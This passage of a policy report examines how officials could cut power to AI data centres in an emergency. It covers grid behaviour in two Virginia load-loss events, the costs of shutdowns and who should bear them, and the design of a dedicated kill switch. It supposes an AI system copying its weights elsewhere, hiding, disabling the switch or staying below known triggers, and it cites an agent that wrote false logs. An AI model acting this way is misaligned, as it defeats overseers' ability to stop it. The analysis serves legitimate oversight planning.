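| 1 GW | 0.21 Hz per second | 0.025 Hz per second |
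| 3.8 GW | 0.79 Hz per second | 0.095 Hz per second |

### Two accidental tests in Virginia

Grid operators in northern Virginia have already dealt with sudden losses larger than the 1,037 MW that the computers at New Carlisle can draw.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to the ground, failed and short-circuited a 230,000-volt line. Breakers disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, then automatically reconnected it several times. Utilities routinely set breakers to do this because most faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. No short circuit lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

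About 1,500 MW of load, all of it data centres, left the grid, and NERC found that the customers' own equipment had disconnected it. Many sites had controls that count voltage dips and typically move the site to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left then. That load stayed off the grid for hours because staff at these sites have to reconnect by hand. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 Hz in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it.

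The second event was larger. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports the preliminary findings of PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion Energy, the local utility. Badly tightened bolts had apparently let a connection overheat until a conductor pulled free. The protection equipment worked as designed and cleared each fault within about 50 milliseconds.

| Time on 22 July 2026 | Event |
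|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line trips, reconnects at once and trips again |
| 07:56:25 to 07:56:30 | Attempts to reconnect from each end fail |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 MW of load leaves the grid |
| 07:57:25 to 07:57:30 | The last attempts fail, and the line stays off |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |
| 07:59:05 | The first reactor, a device that lowers voltage, comes on |
| 08:06 | PJM's supply and demand are back within limits |

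Load dropped off the grid in two waves, and the overall loss was about 3,800 MW. Early reports of roughly 3,000 MW probably counted only the first wave. The two waves add up to more than the overall figure, perhaps because some load returned between them. Dominion's area lost 22% of its demand within about a minute, and PJM as a whole lost almost 4%. The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors detected voltage disturbances from Washington to Chicago. Customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

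PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the first. The second wave came ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line, so controls that count voltage dips may also have contributed.

The computers almost certainly kept running in both events. The loads moved to backup supplies, and neither NERC nor PJM reports any interruption to computing. In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer writing in a personal capacity, describes how a facility in this situation keeps computing without losing a transaction. Both events therefore show only how a grid responds to losing the load.

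PJM said in August that the event had no significant effect on reliability. By November, when it was also asking regulators to approve new rules, it was describing the threats as serious. The measurements support the August account for that morning. The frequency rose by less than a tenth of the 1.2 Hz that PJM expects data centres to tolerate indefinitely. But PJM was supplying nearly 100 GW at the time, so many turbines were running. Fewer would be running on a mild night, and Savalia notes that machines already at their minimum output can't reduce it further.

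### Planning a deliberate cut

A deliberate cut should disturb the grid less than an accident of the same size. Opening a breaker on purpose causes no short circuit, so the controls at neighbouring sites have no voltage dips to count. The grid operator can also prepare for the cut.

When large loads have disconnected by accident, the grid operator has had no chance to prepare. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes reductions that happen in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". Fifteen minutes' notice would let the control room turn down some power stations before the breakers open, and PJM already has a procedure with that timescale. According to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body, PJM warned large customers on 2 July 2026 that they might have to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes, though PJM never had to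 give the order. In an AI emergency, officials wouldn't have to tell the grid operator why they wanted the load switched off.

If people inside the site cooperate, they can disconnect the load in steps. Ten steps of 100 MW, one minute apart, would remove 1 GW in nine minutes. On the example 50 Hz grid, each step would initially raise the frequency by only 0.02 Hz per second. Once the network connections are off, electricians should start with the building that holds the target. A utility cutting power from outside can take only as many steps as the site has separate incoming lines.

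Power stations can reduce their output by the same amount at each step, and grid batteries can absorb what is left over. Voltage needs separate preparation, because turning down a distant power station has little effect on the voltage around the data centre. In July 2026 the first reactor came on nearly three minutes after the fault, but in a planned cut operators could switch reactors in and capacitors out as the load falls. They would also want power stations near the site to be running, since these can hold the voltage down automatically by absorbing reactive power. In Wharton's example from the July event, a nearby generator absorbed almost twice as much reactive power as one further away.

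The operator should also prepare to lose more load than the order covers. The second wave of load loss in July was 37% as large as the first. If a 1 GW cut in a dense cluster of data centres led to a further loss in the same proportion, the grid would lose nearly 1.4 GW in total. This is a cautious allowance, because a planned cut wouldn't begin with the faults that triggered the first wave.

How many sites can safely be switched off at once depends on the grid and the time of day. ERCOT, which runs Texas's separate grid, calculated in 2025 that it could lose about 2.6 GW of demand at once under unfavourable conditions before the frequency rose above its limit of 60.4 Hz. Britain's operator has to be ready to lose an undersea cable exporting about 1.4 GW. If an AI system is spread over three 1 GW sites, switching them off together gives it the least time to react but is hardest on the grid.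 Disconnecting all three from the internet simultaneously and then cutting their power about ten minutes apart would resolve most of this conflict, since PJM took roughly ten minutes to rebalance supply and demand in July.

Sites with their own power stations need a different shutdown sequence. Disabling idle backup generators has no effect on the grid, but stopping turbines that are already supplying the computers can suddenly increase what the site draws from the utility. At Colossus 1, the increase could be almost 200 MW. Staff should reduce the computers' load before the turbines' output, or reduce both together. In Freestone County, Texas, by contrast, switching off the 760 MW data centre while the gas plant next door kept running would send up to 760 MW of extra power onto the grid.

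Dominion also found that one data centre fed electricity back into the faulted line during three of the attempts to reconnect it. Engineers carrying out a cut should therefore test for voltage on both sides of the open breaker before anyone works on the line.

Restoring the load can cause the opposite problem, a sudden shortage. NERC recommends that agreements with large customers include a maximum rate for reconnecting. Planners also have to account for neighbouring sites that moved to backup power during the cut. Some types of UPS return to the grid automatically within moments, while others wait for staff, so a few hundred megawatts could return unscheduled. The grid operator should call those sites and give each a time to reconnect.

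### New rules for large loads

Most of the new American rules concern "ride-through", meaning that a data centre stays connected during a brief disturbance.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| NERC alert | Issued 4 May, no penalties | Utilities gather data on how large computing sites behave and reconnect |
| NERC standards, first phase | With the federal regulator | Connection requirements and data for computer models |
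| ERCOT ride-through rule | In force since 1 August | Sites stay connected through specified voltage dips |
| PJM ride-through rule | Proposed to start on 16 January 2027 | Similar, with a year for existing sites to comply |

NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), the May alert, lists actions that utilities and grid operators should take on existing and new computing loads. These actions are not mandatory, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). On 16 July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reports that they would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW that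 connect at 100,000 volts or more. A 30 MW colocation building would be exempt. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November. The first phase of NERC's standards won't set minimum ride-through requirements. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

The Texas rule is already in force but exempts many existing sites, including those that were operating by 14 November 2025 (Egan and Choi, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, 2026). PJM's proposal would cover existing sites too, and PJM puts the computing load already in its region at about 10 GW (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026).

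PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (September 2026) would require a site to stay connected for a quarter of a second when the voltage fell below half of normal, and to restore at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It would generally forbid controls that disconnect a site after counting voltage dips. If a site's equipment made such controls unavoidable, the site would have to tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. The 2024 fault produced six dips in 82 seconds, each much shorter than a quarter of a second, so data centres meeting this standard should have stayed connected.

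These rules would help with a deliberate cut, mainly by making neighbouring data centres less likely to disconnect as well. Utilities are also collecting information that would fill several gaps in a planner's inventory. According to POWER, NERC has used its alert to ask for UPS settings, reconnection times and the rates at which load can fall and rise. But neither these rules nor Texas's Senate Bill 6 require a site to stop its computers on command.

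Rules on how quickly load may change are further behind. FERC told PJM in June that it was concerned about the lack of such rules, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). PJM plans to develop them in early 2027. They should include an exception for emergency orders, or a data centre's lawyers could cite the limit as a reason to shut down slowly.

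### Data centres that cut demand on request

Some data centres have shown that they can reduce their load gradually to help the grid. In May 2025 the software company Emerald AI ran a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, with Oracle, Nvidia and a local utility. Its software slowed or paused jobs that could wait, which cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours during peak demand. The trial was small. At 12 kW for every eight chips, the cluster would have drawn about 400 kW, so the reduction was about 100 kW, a ten-thousandth of the load of a 1 GW site.

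Larger reductions look feasible for training. Mughees and colleagues report that a training site's power can fall from nearly full load to 20% or 25% within seconds in normal operation, when the chips wait for one another or save a checkpoint. An operator could therefore remove most of the load gradually, by pausing training on one group of machines at a time, before anyone opened a breaker. Inference is harder to reduce this way because users are waiting for answers and the operator generally can't delay their requests.

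But a voluntary reduction works only if the operator still controls the software that carries it out and the AI system hasn't compromised that software. It also leaves the chips powered, and a model that has lost a quarter of its power may keep running more slowly.

Much of what grid operators count as demand reduction doesn't slow the computers. For example, a federal emergency order for PJM's region in July 2026 covered the use of backup generators at large sites, as one did during Winter Storm Fern (Dajewski, 2026, *July Hot Weather Operations*).

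Contracts for voluntary reductions could still make a forced cut easier to prepare. PJM has proposed curtailing new large customers during power shortages if they don't bring their own supply, according to EUCI's *Facing Economic, Capacity and Regulatory Pressures, PJM Offers New Policies*. To take part in any such scheme, a site needs staff who answer the control room's calls and a known rate at which it can reduce its load, both of which a planner could use in an AI emergency.

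## What a shutdown would cost

Colgan and colleagues rank cutting the power as the most costly step on their ladder of responses. The cost depends on how much an official switches off, for how long, and who relies on it. The site's owner loses sales, customers lose services, and the state may lose computers that its armed forces or cyber defenders use.

### The owner's losses

Contract prices for AI computing can be used to estimate the revenue a shutdown would lose. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay under commitments of different lengths. The last column converts each price into a daily loss for a site whose computers draw 1 GW.

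| Basis | Revenue per MW per year | Revenue per GW per day |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's five-year contract with the data centre company IREN | $9.7 million | $27 million |
| HSBC's estimate of what the biggest cloud companies earn | $17 to $18 million | $47 to $49 million |
| Contracts of three to six months with the cloud company CoreWeave | about $40 million | $110 million |

A landlord with a five-year contract would lose about $27 million a day. An AI company that had to replace the capacity at once would pay closer to the short-term price, if it could find any for sale. *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* (Vaughan) reports that Anthropic has signed $530 billion of data centre leases and is pressing its partners to finish sooner. A spare gigawatt is therefore unlikely to be available. Anthropic's revenue gives a figure between the two. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports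 quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion and 5 GW of capacity for 2026, or $37 million per GW per day. The true figure is probably higher, because some of that capacity may not have been running yet.

The owner saves the cost of electricity while the site is off, but at $60 per megawatt-hour this saves only $1.4 million a day for a 1 GW site.

A 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computers and related equipment, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). If the equipment lasts five years, it loses about $15 million of value every day, whether or not anyone uses it. Adding this loss to lost revenue would count the same money twice, because the owner was going to cover it from that revenue.

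Damaged hardware would add to the cost. If 1% of the equipment failed to restart, replacing it would cost about $280 million, more than two days of revenue even at the highest price. There is no good evidence for the 1% figure, and an orderly shutdown should do less damage than a sudden one. The worst case is probably a power cut that stops the cooling while the chips are still running.

When the power is cut, a training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint. If the operator saves one every half hour, an unannounced cut loses 15 minutes of work on average, worth about $1.1 million at the highest price. Interruptions of this kind are routine. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and training was still productive more than 90% of the time.

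The company would lose far more if investigators kept the weights, because ninety days of training on 1 GW is worth between $2.4 billion and $9.9 billion at the prices in the table. If the alarm was false, the company should get the weights back and can carry on. Losing a dangerous model after a real alarm isn't a cost of cutting the power.

### What customers lose

Customers can lose much more than the owner. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, estimates that downtime costs a very large company $15,000 a minute, or $900,000 an hour (reported in Millward, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*). If a cut at a 1 GW site stopped 100 such companies for eight hours, it would cost them $720 million in total and the owner at most $37 million.

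*The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026), by Splunk and Oxford Economics, relies on a survey of 2,000 executives, and Splunk benefits when outages look expensive. Another survey suggests that most outages cost much less. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites the Uptime Institute's finding that 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, an amount reached in less than seven minutes at Splunk's rate.

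Estimates for particular outages are more useful. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion, according to the World Economic Forum. AccuWeather's *We finally know what caused the global tech outage* put the losses at $1.94 billion in health care and $1.15 billion in banking, together more than half of that total. TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions* put the worldwide loss at about $15 billion. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they checked.

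The CrowdStrike outage is a poor model for a power cut, however, because it disabled customers' own computers around the world, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Switching off a data centre leaves customers' own computers working.

Amazon's cloud failure of 20 October 2025 is a closer match, because it began in one group of data centres in northern Virginia. The most severe phase lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes, and a patchier one lasted another seven and a half hours. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) puts American companies' losses at $500 million to $650 million. Estimates of the insured losses vary far more, from $38 million to $581 million across more than 70,000 organisations, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. Such figures come from models, often built by firms that sell insurance or monitoring, and nobody audits them afterwards.

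Microsoft's email and office services failed for almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. Estimates of the insured losses ranged from $100 million to $700 million (Howard 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*). The affected customers included police departments, schools, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic. An official planning a power cut should therefore not rely on one company's email to reach the people who have to carry it out.

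The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that November's technology failures cost the United States more than $6 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). That total can't be used to estimate the cost of shutting down a data centre, because it includes a separate fault in the air traffic system. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights on 13 November alone, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

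The best comparison for cutting the power to a single site is a failure in London on 20 October 2026, when an underground cable fault cut the main electricity supply to one of the three groups of data centres in Google's London region. A badly configured controller then delayed the return of power. Haranas reports that the failure affected banks, courts, hospitals and Royal Mail. It lasted seven hours and 52 minutes and reached as far as Singapore, where the banking app Revolut listed 27 services as partly unavailable, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026). Many customers lost service even though Google's two other groups of data centres in the city were running. Not all customers pay for a second copy of their systems, and that copy may still depend on something in the first building.

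### How a deliberate cut would differ

After an accident, everybody tries to restore service as fast as possible, but after a deliberate cut, officials keep the site off until investigators have examined it, which could take days. Customers who can work with paper forms for eight hours may not be able to do so for three days.

Customers may also lose the usual fallback of having their cloud company run the model in another building, because officials can't allow that for a dangerous model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers could still switch to other models. But a hospital that has built its software around one model would need time to test a replacement, even if its computers were working.

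Officials can limit the harm by choosing what to switch off and when. They can leave a bank's racks on, pick an hour when fewer people are using the service, and warn hospitals by telephone. A warning could alert the AI system, though, if it can read the hospital's messages. The cheapest way to reduce customers' losses is to prepare them beforehand, and McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, tells businesses that they need a plan for a shutdown. They also need to test it, because recovery systems can have problems too. Frank (2026), in *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites*, reports that in November the payroll company Workday restricted access to some of its systems because of a problem in its disaster-recovery environment.

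### Costs to the state

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use models from some of the same companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Much secret work runs in separate data centres, so switching off a commercial site might not interrupt it, but the official ordering the cut may not be allowed to know whether it would. The defence ministry could solve this without disclosing its list of sites by having a duty officer who can tell the official whether anything at a given address needs to stay on.

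Cyber defence is harder to separate. If a hospital uses an AI model to spot intruders and officials shut that model down, the hospital loses its protection while surviving copies of the dangerous system may still be attacking. Ordinary criminals would also take advantage of the shutdown. On the day of the CrowdStrike failure, the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that criminals were already using the outage to trick people into giving up passwords. A fallback that uses a different company's model avoids most of this risk.

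A short power cut would do little to help rivals catch up, which is another concern for governments. If a company with 5 GW loses a 1 GW site for three days, it loses the equivalent of 0.6 days of its total computing. Even if the whole American industry stopped for a week, a rival four months behind and working at its usual pace would close only about 6% of the gap. The concern would be more justified if a shutdown lasted months, or if repeated cuts drove companies to build elsewhere.

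### When a cut is worth its cost

An official has to decide before knowing whether the alarm is real. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the alarm is real.
- f is the share of the harm that the cut would prevent.
- L is the harm that a real incident would do without the cut.
- C is the cost of the cut.

The cut prevents f × L of harm if the alarm is real and nothing if it is false, so on average it prevents p × f × L. The official pays C either way. The cut is worth making when

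p × f × L > C

or, rearranged, when p > C ÷ (f × L).

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a 1 GW site stays off for three days. At the short-term price, the lost computing is worth $330 million. Allowing $170 million for repairs and customers' losses gives C = $0.5 billion. Suppose also that L is $100 billion and that the cut would prevent 30% of it. Then

p > 0.5 ÷ (0.3 × 100) = 1.7%.

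An official who thought there was a one-in-fifty chance that the alarm was real should order the cut. But if the site's generators keep the computers running, or the system already has copies elsewhere, the cut might prevent only 3% of the harm. The probability needed to justify it would then be ten times higher, about 17%.

Finding the copies and disabling the generators is therefore worthwhile, because both raise f, and doubling f strengthens the case for a shutdown as much as halving the cost. The result is also sensitive to C. The $170 million allowance suits a training site, or one whose customers can go elsewhere. If hospitals and banks depended on the site and the total cost was $2 billion, p would have to exceed 6.7% with f at 0.3.

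The formula compares the cut with doing nothing, but officials will usually have other options. Suppose they could switch off one tenant's hall for $5 million and prevent 28% of the harm, or the whole site for $500 million and prevent 30%. Both pass the test if the probability that the alarm is real, p, is 2%. But the extra $495 million for the whole site prevents only another two percentage points of the harm, or $2 billion if the alarm is real. The extra spending is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.495 ÷ 2, about 25%. Officials should therefore apply the test to the added cost and benefit of each wider cut, not just to the totals.

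### From one hall to a whole country

The table applies the same formula at four scales, with L still at $100 billion and the power off for three days.

| What officials switch off | Illustrative cost | p needed if f = 0.3 | p needed if f = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant's hall (10 MW) | $5 million | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| One AI site (1 GW) | $500 million | 1.7% | 17% |
| One large cloud region | $5 billion | 17% | Never worth it |
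| All data centres in the United States | $50 billion | Never worth it | Never worth it |

Shutting down a hall would cost a hundredth as much as shutting down a site, in proportion to its power. A three-day regional shutdown would cost between $3.6 billion and $4.6 billion at the hourly rate of losses in Amazon's 2025 outage. In 2018 the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide estimated that losing a leading American cloud provider for three to six days would cost $15 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2018). That scenario covered a whole provider rather than one region, but companies depend on the cloud more now.

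No past outage gives a usable estimate of the cost to a whole country. The $50 billion estimate assumes that the United States produces about $90 billion of goods and services a day and would lose roughly a fifth of that. This assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Payments, food deliveries and telephone networks all use data centres, and once they had all stopped together, any one of them would be hard to restart.

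A wider cut may stop more copies, so f would normally rise from one row to the next, but it would not rise if the remaining copies are abroad. If f is 0.3 and there is a 10% chance that the alarm is real, the harm would have to exceed $1.7 trillion to justify switching off every data centre in the country.

Switching off only the largest AI sites would be much cheaper. Ten 1 GW sites would together lose between $270 million and $1.1 billion a day in revenue, and most banks and hospitals would keep their ordinary computing. A government that wants a national shutdown option should plan to switch off only the largest sites.

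### Repeated false alarms

At a threshold near 2%, about 49 of every 50 cuts would be mistakes. Fifty cuts at $0.5 billion each would cost $25 billion and prevent $30 billion of harm, so in theory the policy would just about pay for itself.

In practice, f would probably fall after several false alarms, because engineers would take longer to act and customers would lobby for exemptions. If it fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the 50 cuts would prevent only $20 billion of harm and the policy would lose money. A foreign government could also plant evidence to make a rival switch off its own data centres, which would be cheaper than attacking them.

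A quick check before the cut can greatly increase the net gain. Suppose investigators can rule out nine false alarms in ten within an hour and never dismiss a real one, but the delay lets the system copy itself further and reduces f to 0.27. About five false alarms and the real one would then lead to a cut. The six cuts would cost $3 billion and prevent $27 billion of harm, a net gain of $24 billion, compared with $5 billion without the check. This is another reason to disconnect the site's network first and cut the power only after the check. If the system could do most of its damage within the hour, it would be better to cut the power without waiting for the check.

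### Harms that money doesn't measure

People may die whether or not officials cut the power, since an AI system could attack hospitals and a power cut could disable them. Officials could convert deaths into money, as transport departments do when they decide whether to rebuild a dangerous junction, but it is clearer to list deaths separately from financial costs. An official can then see, for example, that a cut is expected to cause two deaths and prevent 50, without having to agree on a price for each life.

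The formula breaks down when the possible harm is human extinction, because a large enough L can justify any cut, however unlikely the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses the precautionary principle to argue that states must regulate the development of AI. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm. The principle works less well for an emergency order, because a mistaken national shutdown could also do serious and irreversible harm, so precaution would count against the cut too. In an emergency, it is better to write down p and f, from evidence about the alarm and the site, before discussing how bad the outcome might be.

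A very wide cut could also cause some of the loss of control it was meant to prevent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. A government that had switched off its country's data centres and could no longer pay pensions or dispatch ambulances would have lost some control, though the loss would be reversible if engineers could restart the sites.

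### Who should pay for a mistake

The simplest rule is that whoever suffers a loss bears it. The law already comes close to this, since the American gold mine case suggests that owners have no constitutional right to payment when the government only orders them to stop operating. Supporters can argue that the rule encourages customers to keep a fallback. It also spares officials from worrying about compensation in an emergency.

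Most customers can't protect themselves against these losses. Coyer and Alafriz (2025), in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, found that contracts and insurance give little relief after a widespread outage, and that smaller firms have little power to negotiate better terms. In the Lloyd's study, companies outside the thousand largest bore 62% of the losses. Cloud companies usually compensate customers with a credit against the next bill, which isn't based on what the customer lost. Insurers would have covered at most a fifth of the $15 billion worldwide loss from the CrowdStrike outage, according to estimates in TweakTown.

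A deliberate power cut would probably leave more people uninsured than Microsoft's November outage did. *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million* (Recamara, 2026) reports that insurance payments after that outage depended on waiting periods and on whether a policy covered non-malicious failures. Many cyber policies also exclude power failures and government acts, and a deliberate cut would be both.

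The case for making the AI developer pay is that it profits from the system and is best placed to monitor it. But developers would report fewer warnings if each report might lead to a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars. Charging the developer also seems unfair when it did nothing wrong and the alarm was an official's mistake.

If the state compensates operators for a shutdown, officials have a reason to be careful and operators have less reason to resist. But taxpayers would be paying some of the richest companies in the world, and officials might hesitate too long, especially if they expected criticism for every false alarm. If a 2% chance of a real emergency is enough to justify a shutdown, 49 out of 50 shutdowns ordered at that threshold will be false alarms, so an inquiry should judge the official by the evidence available at the time.

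A reasonable compromise is to treat innocent tenants differently from the company whose system caused the alarm. The state would pay the tenants quickly, whether or not the alarm was real, since a bank with servers in the same data centre loses the same amount either way. The state would then recover the money from the system's developer or the firm running it if either had neglected required safeguards. The company whose system caused the alarm would be compensated only if the alarm was false and the company had kept proper records and cooperated.

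The scheme should use fixed rates, because arguments over actual losses can go on for years. Delta Air Lines' chief executive said the CrowdStrike failure had cost the airline as much as $500 million (Michigan Public, 2024). CrowdStrike and Microsoft replied that Delta had refused or ignored offers of help, while Delta's lawyer said that for 65 hours CrowdStrike had only referred the airline to a public website (Fortune, 2024). Compensation for three days without a 1 GW site would cost the state $80 million at the five-year contract price and $330 million at the short-term price. The lower rate is enough to cover a landlord's lost rent without rewarding companies for depending on capacity they can't replace.

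AI companies could finance the scheme through a levy. Suppose officials made one mistaken cut every ten years, costing $0.5 billion, and sites totalling 20 GW shared the bill. Each site would owe $2.5 million a year per gigawatt, less than 0.03% of its revenue even at the five-year price. Careful companies would object to paying for careless ones, so the levy could be higher for companies that failed inspections or reported incidents late.

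## Building, protecting and testing a dedicated switch

A dedicated switch is a control that engineers install and test beforehand so that authorised people can turn off a site's AI hardware in one action. Without one, people have to improvise, finding the right breakers and generators during the emergency. A switch could save at most 5½ of the 29½ hours that officials need when they enter a site against the operator's wishes. A government that buys a switch without settling who may use it, and when, would still spend about ten hours deciding on and issuing the order.

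### Choosing the design

The best place for the switch is usually between the UPS and the racks, where one control covers every power source. Once the breakers there are open, the generators can keep running without powering the computers, and the lighting, cooling and fire protection stay on. The drawback is that the switch would need its own wiring to every breaker. A 100 MW site that feeds its computers in 2 MW blocks has 50 breakers, or 100 if every rack has two separate supplies, as racks in colocation buildings often do.

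| Question | One answer, and what speaks for it | The alternative, and what speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| How do people operate it? | By hand on site: nobody can trip it from far away | Remotely: it works when the staff refuse or nobody is there |
| Who operates it? | The company: its staff know the equipment and are there at night | The utility or the state: they can act when the company won't |
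| How much does it cut? | One hall: other customers keep their power | The whole site: it works when nobody knows which hall to cut |
| When do engineers install it? | During construction: the wiring is cheap and they can test it before the computers arrive | Later: this covers sites that already exist |
| What about on-site generation? | Cut after the UPS: one action covers every source | Stop the engines too: nobody can reconnect them to the racks |

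A utility already has a control room staffed at all hours, but its breakers cut only the grid supply. A switch that only the company controls would depend on the cooperation of a profit-driven firm, a weakness DW pointed out in the American bill. A reasonable compromise is for the state to give the order and the site's staff to carry it out, with a second key in a locked box at the entrance in case they refuse. Fire departments in many American cities already use boxes like this to get into buildings.

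Separate controls for each hall do less harm than one for the whole site, but they help only if somebody knows which systems run in each hall. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* warned that without an inventory of systems and a map of what depends on them, the authorities would have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services. It also noted that an agent's queued tasks may continue after its model stops. The operator therefore needs software controls that freeze those queues and cancel credentials at the same time.

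Retrofitting is easier where racks have two supplies, because electricians can fit the new control to one while the other carries the load. At sites with a single supply, they would have to wait for planned maintenance.

Engineers also have to decide what happens when the switch breaks. Gruetzemacher argues that a compromised circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected. Engineers can achieve this with a release that opens the breaker whenever the release loses its control current, so that cutting the control wire cuts the power. But then damage to the wire, or anyone able to reach it, can black out the hall. That is tolerable in a training hall, because training can resume from the last checkpoint. In a building shared with a bank, a better choice would be a release that opens the breaker only when it receives a signal, plus an alarm that sounds if the wire fails.

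### Simple controls that stay off the internet

Many proposals favour switches with few parts and no network connection. An AI system that has broken into a site's computers can change software, but it can't turn a mechanical key. Some officials and analysts in the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran at RAND suggested that shutdown switches would have to be physically part of the equipment in case its software was compromised. *Dead switches as AI safety tools* proposes a mechanical timer that controls the power, on the grounds that hardware is safer than software.

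*Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) goes furthest. Its "dumb, mechanical" breakers would cut the power to data centres, internet providers and large network exchanges worldwide at the same time each week, unless a person at each facility intervened in the preceding three hours. The design is attractive because if people lose control of a site, its power goes off at the next scheduled cut without anyone having to recognise an emergency or issue an order.

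The timer has serious problems, though. If an emergency began at a random moment, the next cut would come three and a half days later on average, while a one-terabyte model can be transferred out of the building in 13 minutes. If staff remembered to intervene 99.9% of the time, 1,000 facilities would still average one accidental blackout a week between them. Staff would also intervene out of habit. In the Brown University case, the person on duty would have trusted the agent's false logs and kept the power on every week. And a breaker on the building's incoming supply leaves the batteries and generators working.

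A similar idea is to build chips that run only with a valid licence, so that even chips nobody can find could be disabled. But this relies on remote updates, and Slashdot reports that researchers who proposed one version in 2024 warned that criminals could exploit the switch if the makers implemented it badly.

Gruetzemacher and Rosenfeld both hope that a credible switch would deter an AI system from trying to escape human control. It might, but it would also give the system a reason to hide until it had copies elsewhere, or to disable the switch first. Deterrence is too speculative to be the main reason for building a switch.

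### Reactors, trains and stock exchanges

Other industries have decades of experience with emergency stops. In a common type of nuclear reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the electricity fails or the protection system trips, the rods fall and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Many reactors have four separate sets of sensors and trip when any two agree, so one faulty sensor cannot cause or prevent a shutdown. American regulators increase their scrutiny of a reactor that has more than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation, which gives the owner a reason to keep false trips rare while leaving the protection system in place.

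The comparison is limited because a reactor needs backup power to shut down safely. It still produces about 6% of its full-power heat just after a trip, so backup generators run the cooling pumps. At a data centre, the same kind of generator can keep the servers running after the power is cut.

Trains brake automatically if they lose air pressure, and many also brake if the driver stops responding. But stopping in a tunnel can be dangerous because a fire there would be hard to escape, so on many newer trains the driver can override a passenger's emergency brake until the train is out. A data centre switch could likewise allow a short delay while a hospital moves to its fallback, provided the network is already off.

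Officials should keep some of the shutdown thresholds secret and have discretion to act earlier, because an AI system that knew the exact trigger could stay just below it. American stock exchanges use public, automatic thresholds. They halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. These rules worked on four days in March 2020. China's version, which closed the market for the day after a 7% fall, did badly. It was triggered twice in four days in January 2016, partly because investors hurried to sell before the limit, and the regulator then suspended it.

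Gruetzemacher thinks automatic trips are generally unsuitable for shutting down infrastructure on a large scale, because a false positive would do so much damage. For a data centre, it makes sense to automate pausing a suspicious agent but have people decide whether to cut the power. Axios reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would operate at the level of the model.

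### The switch as a target

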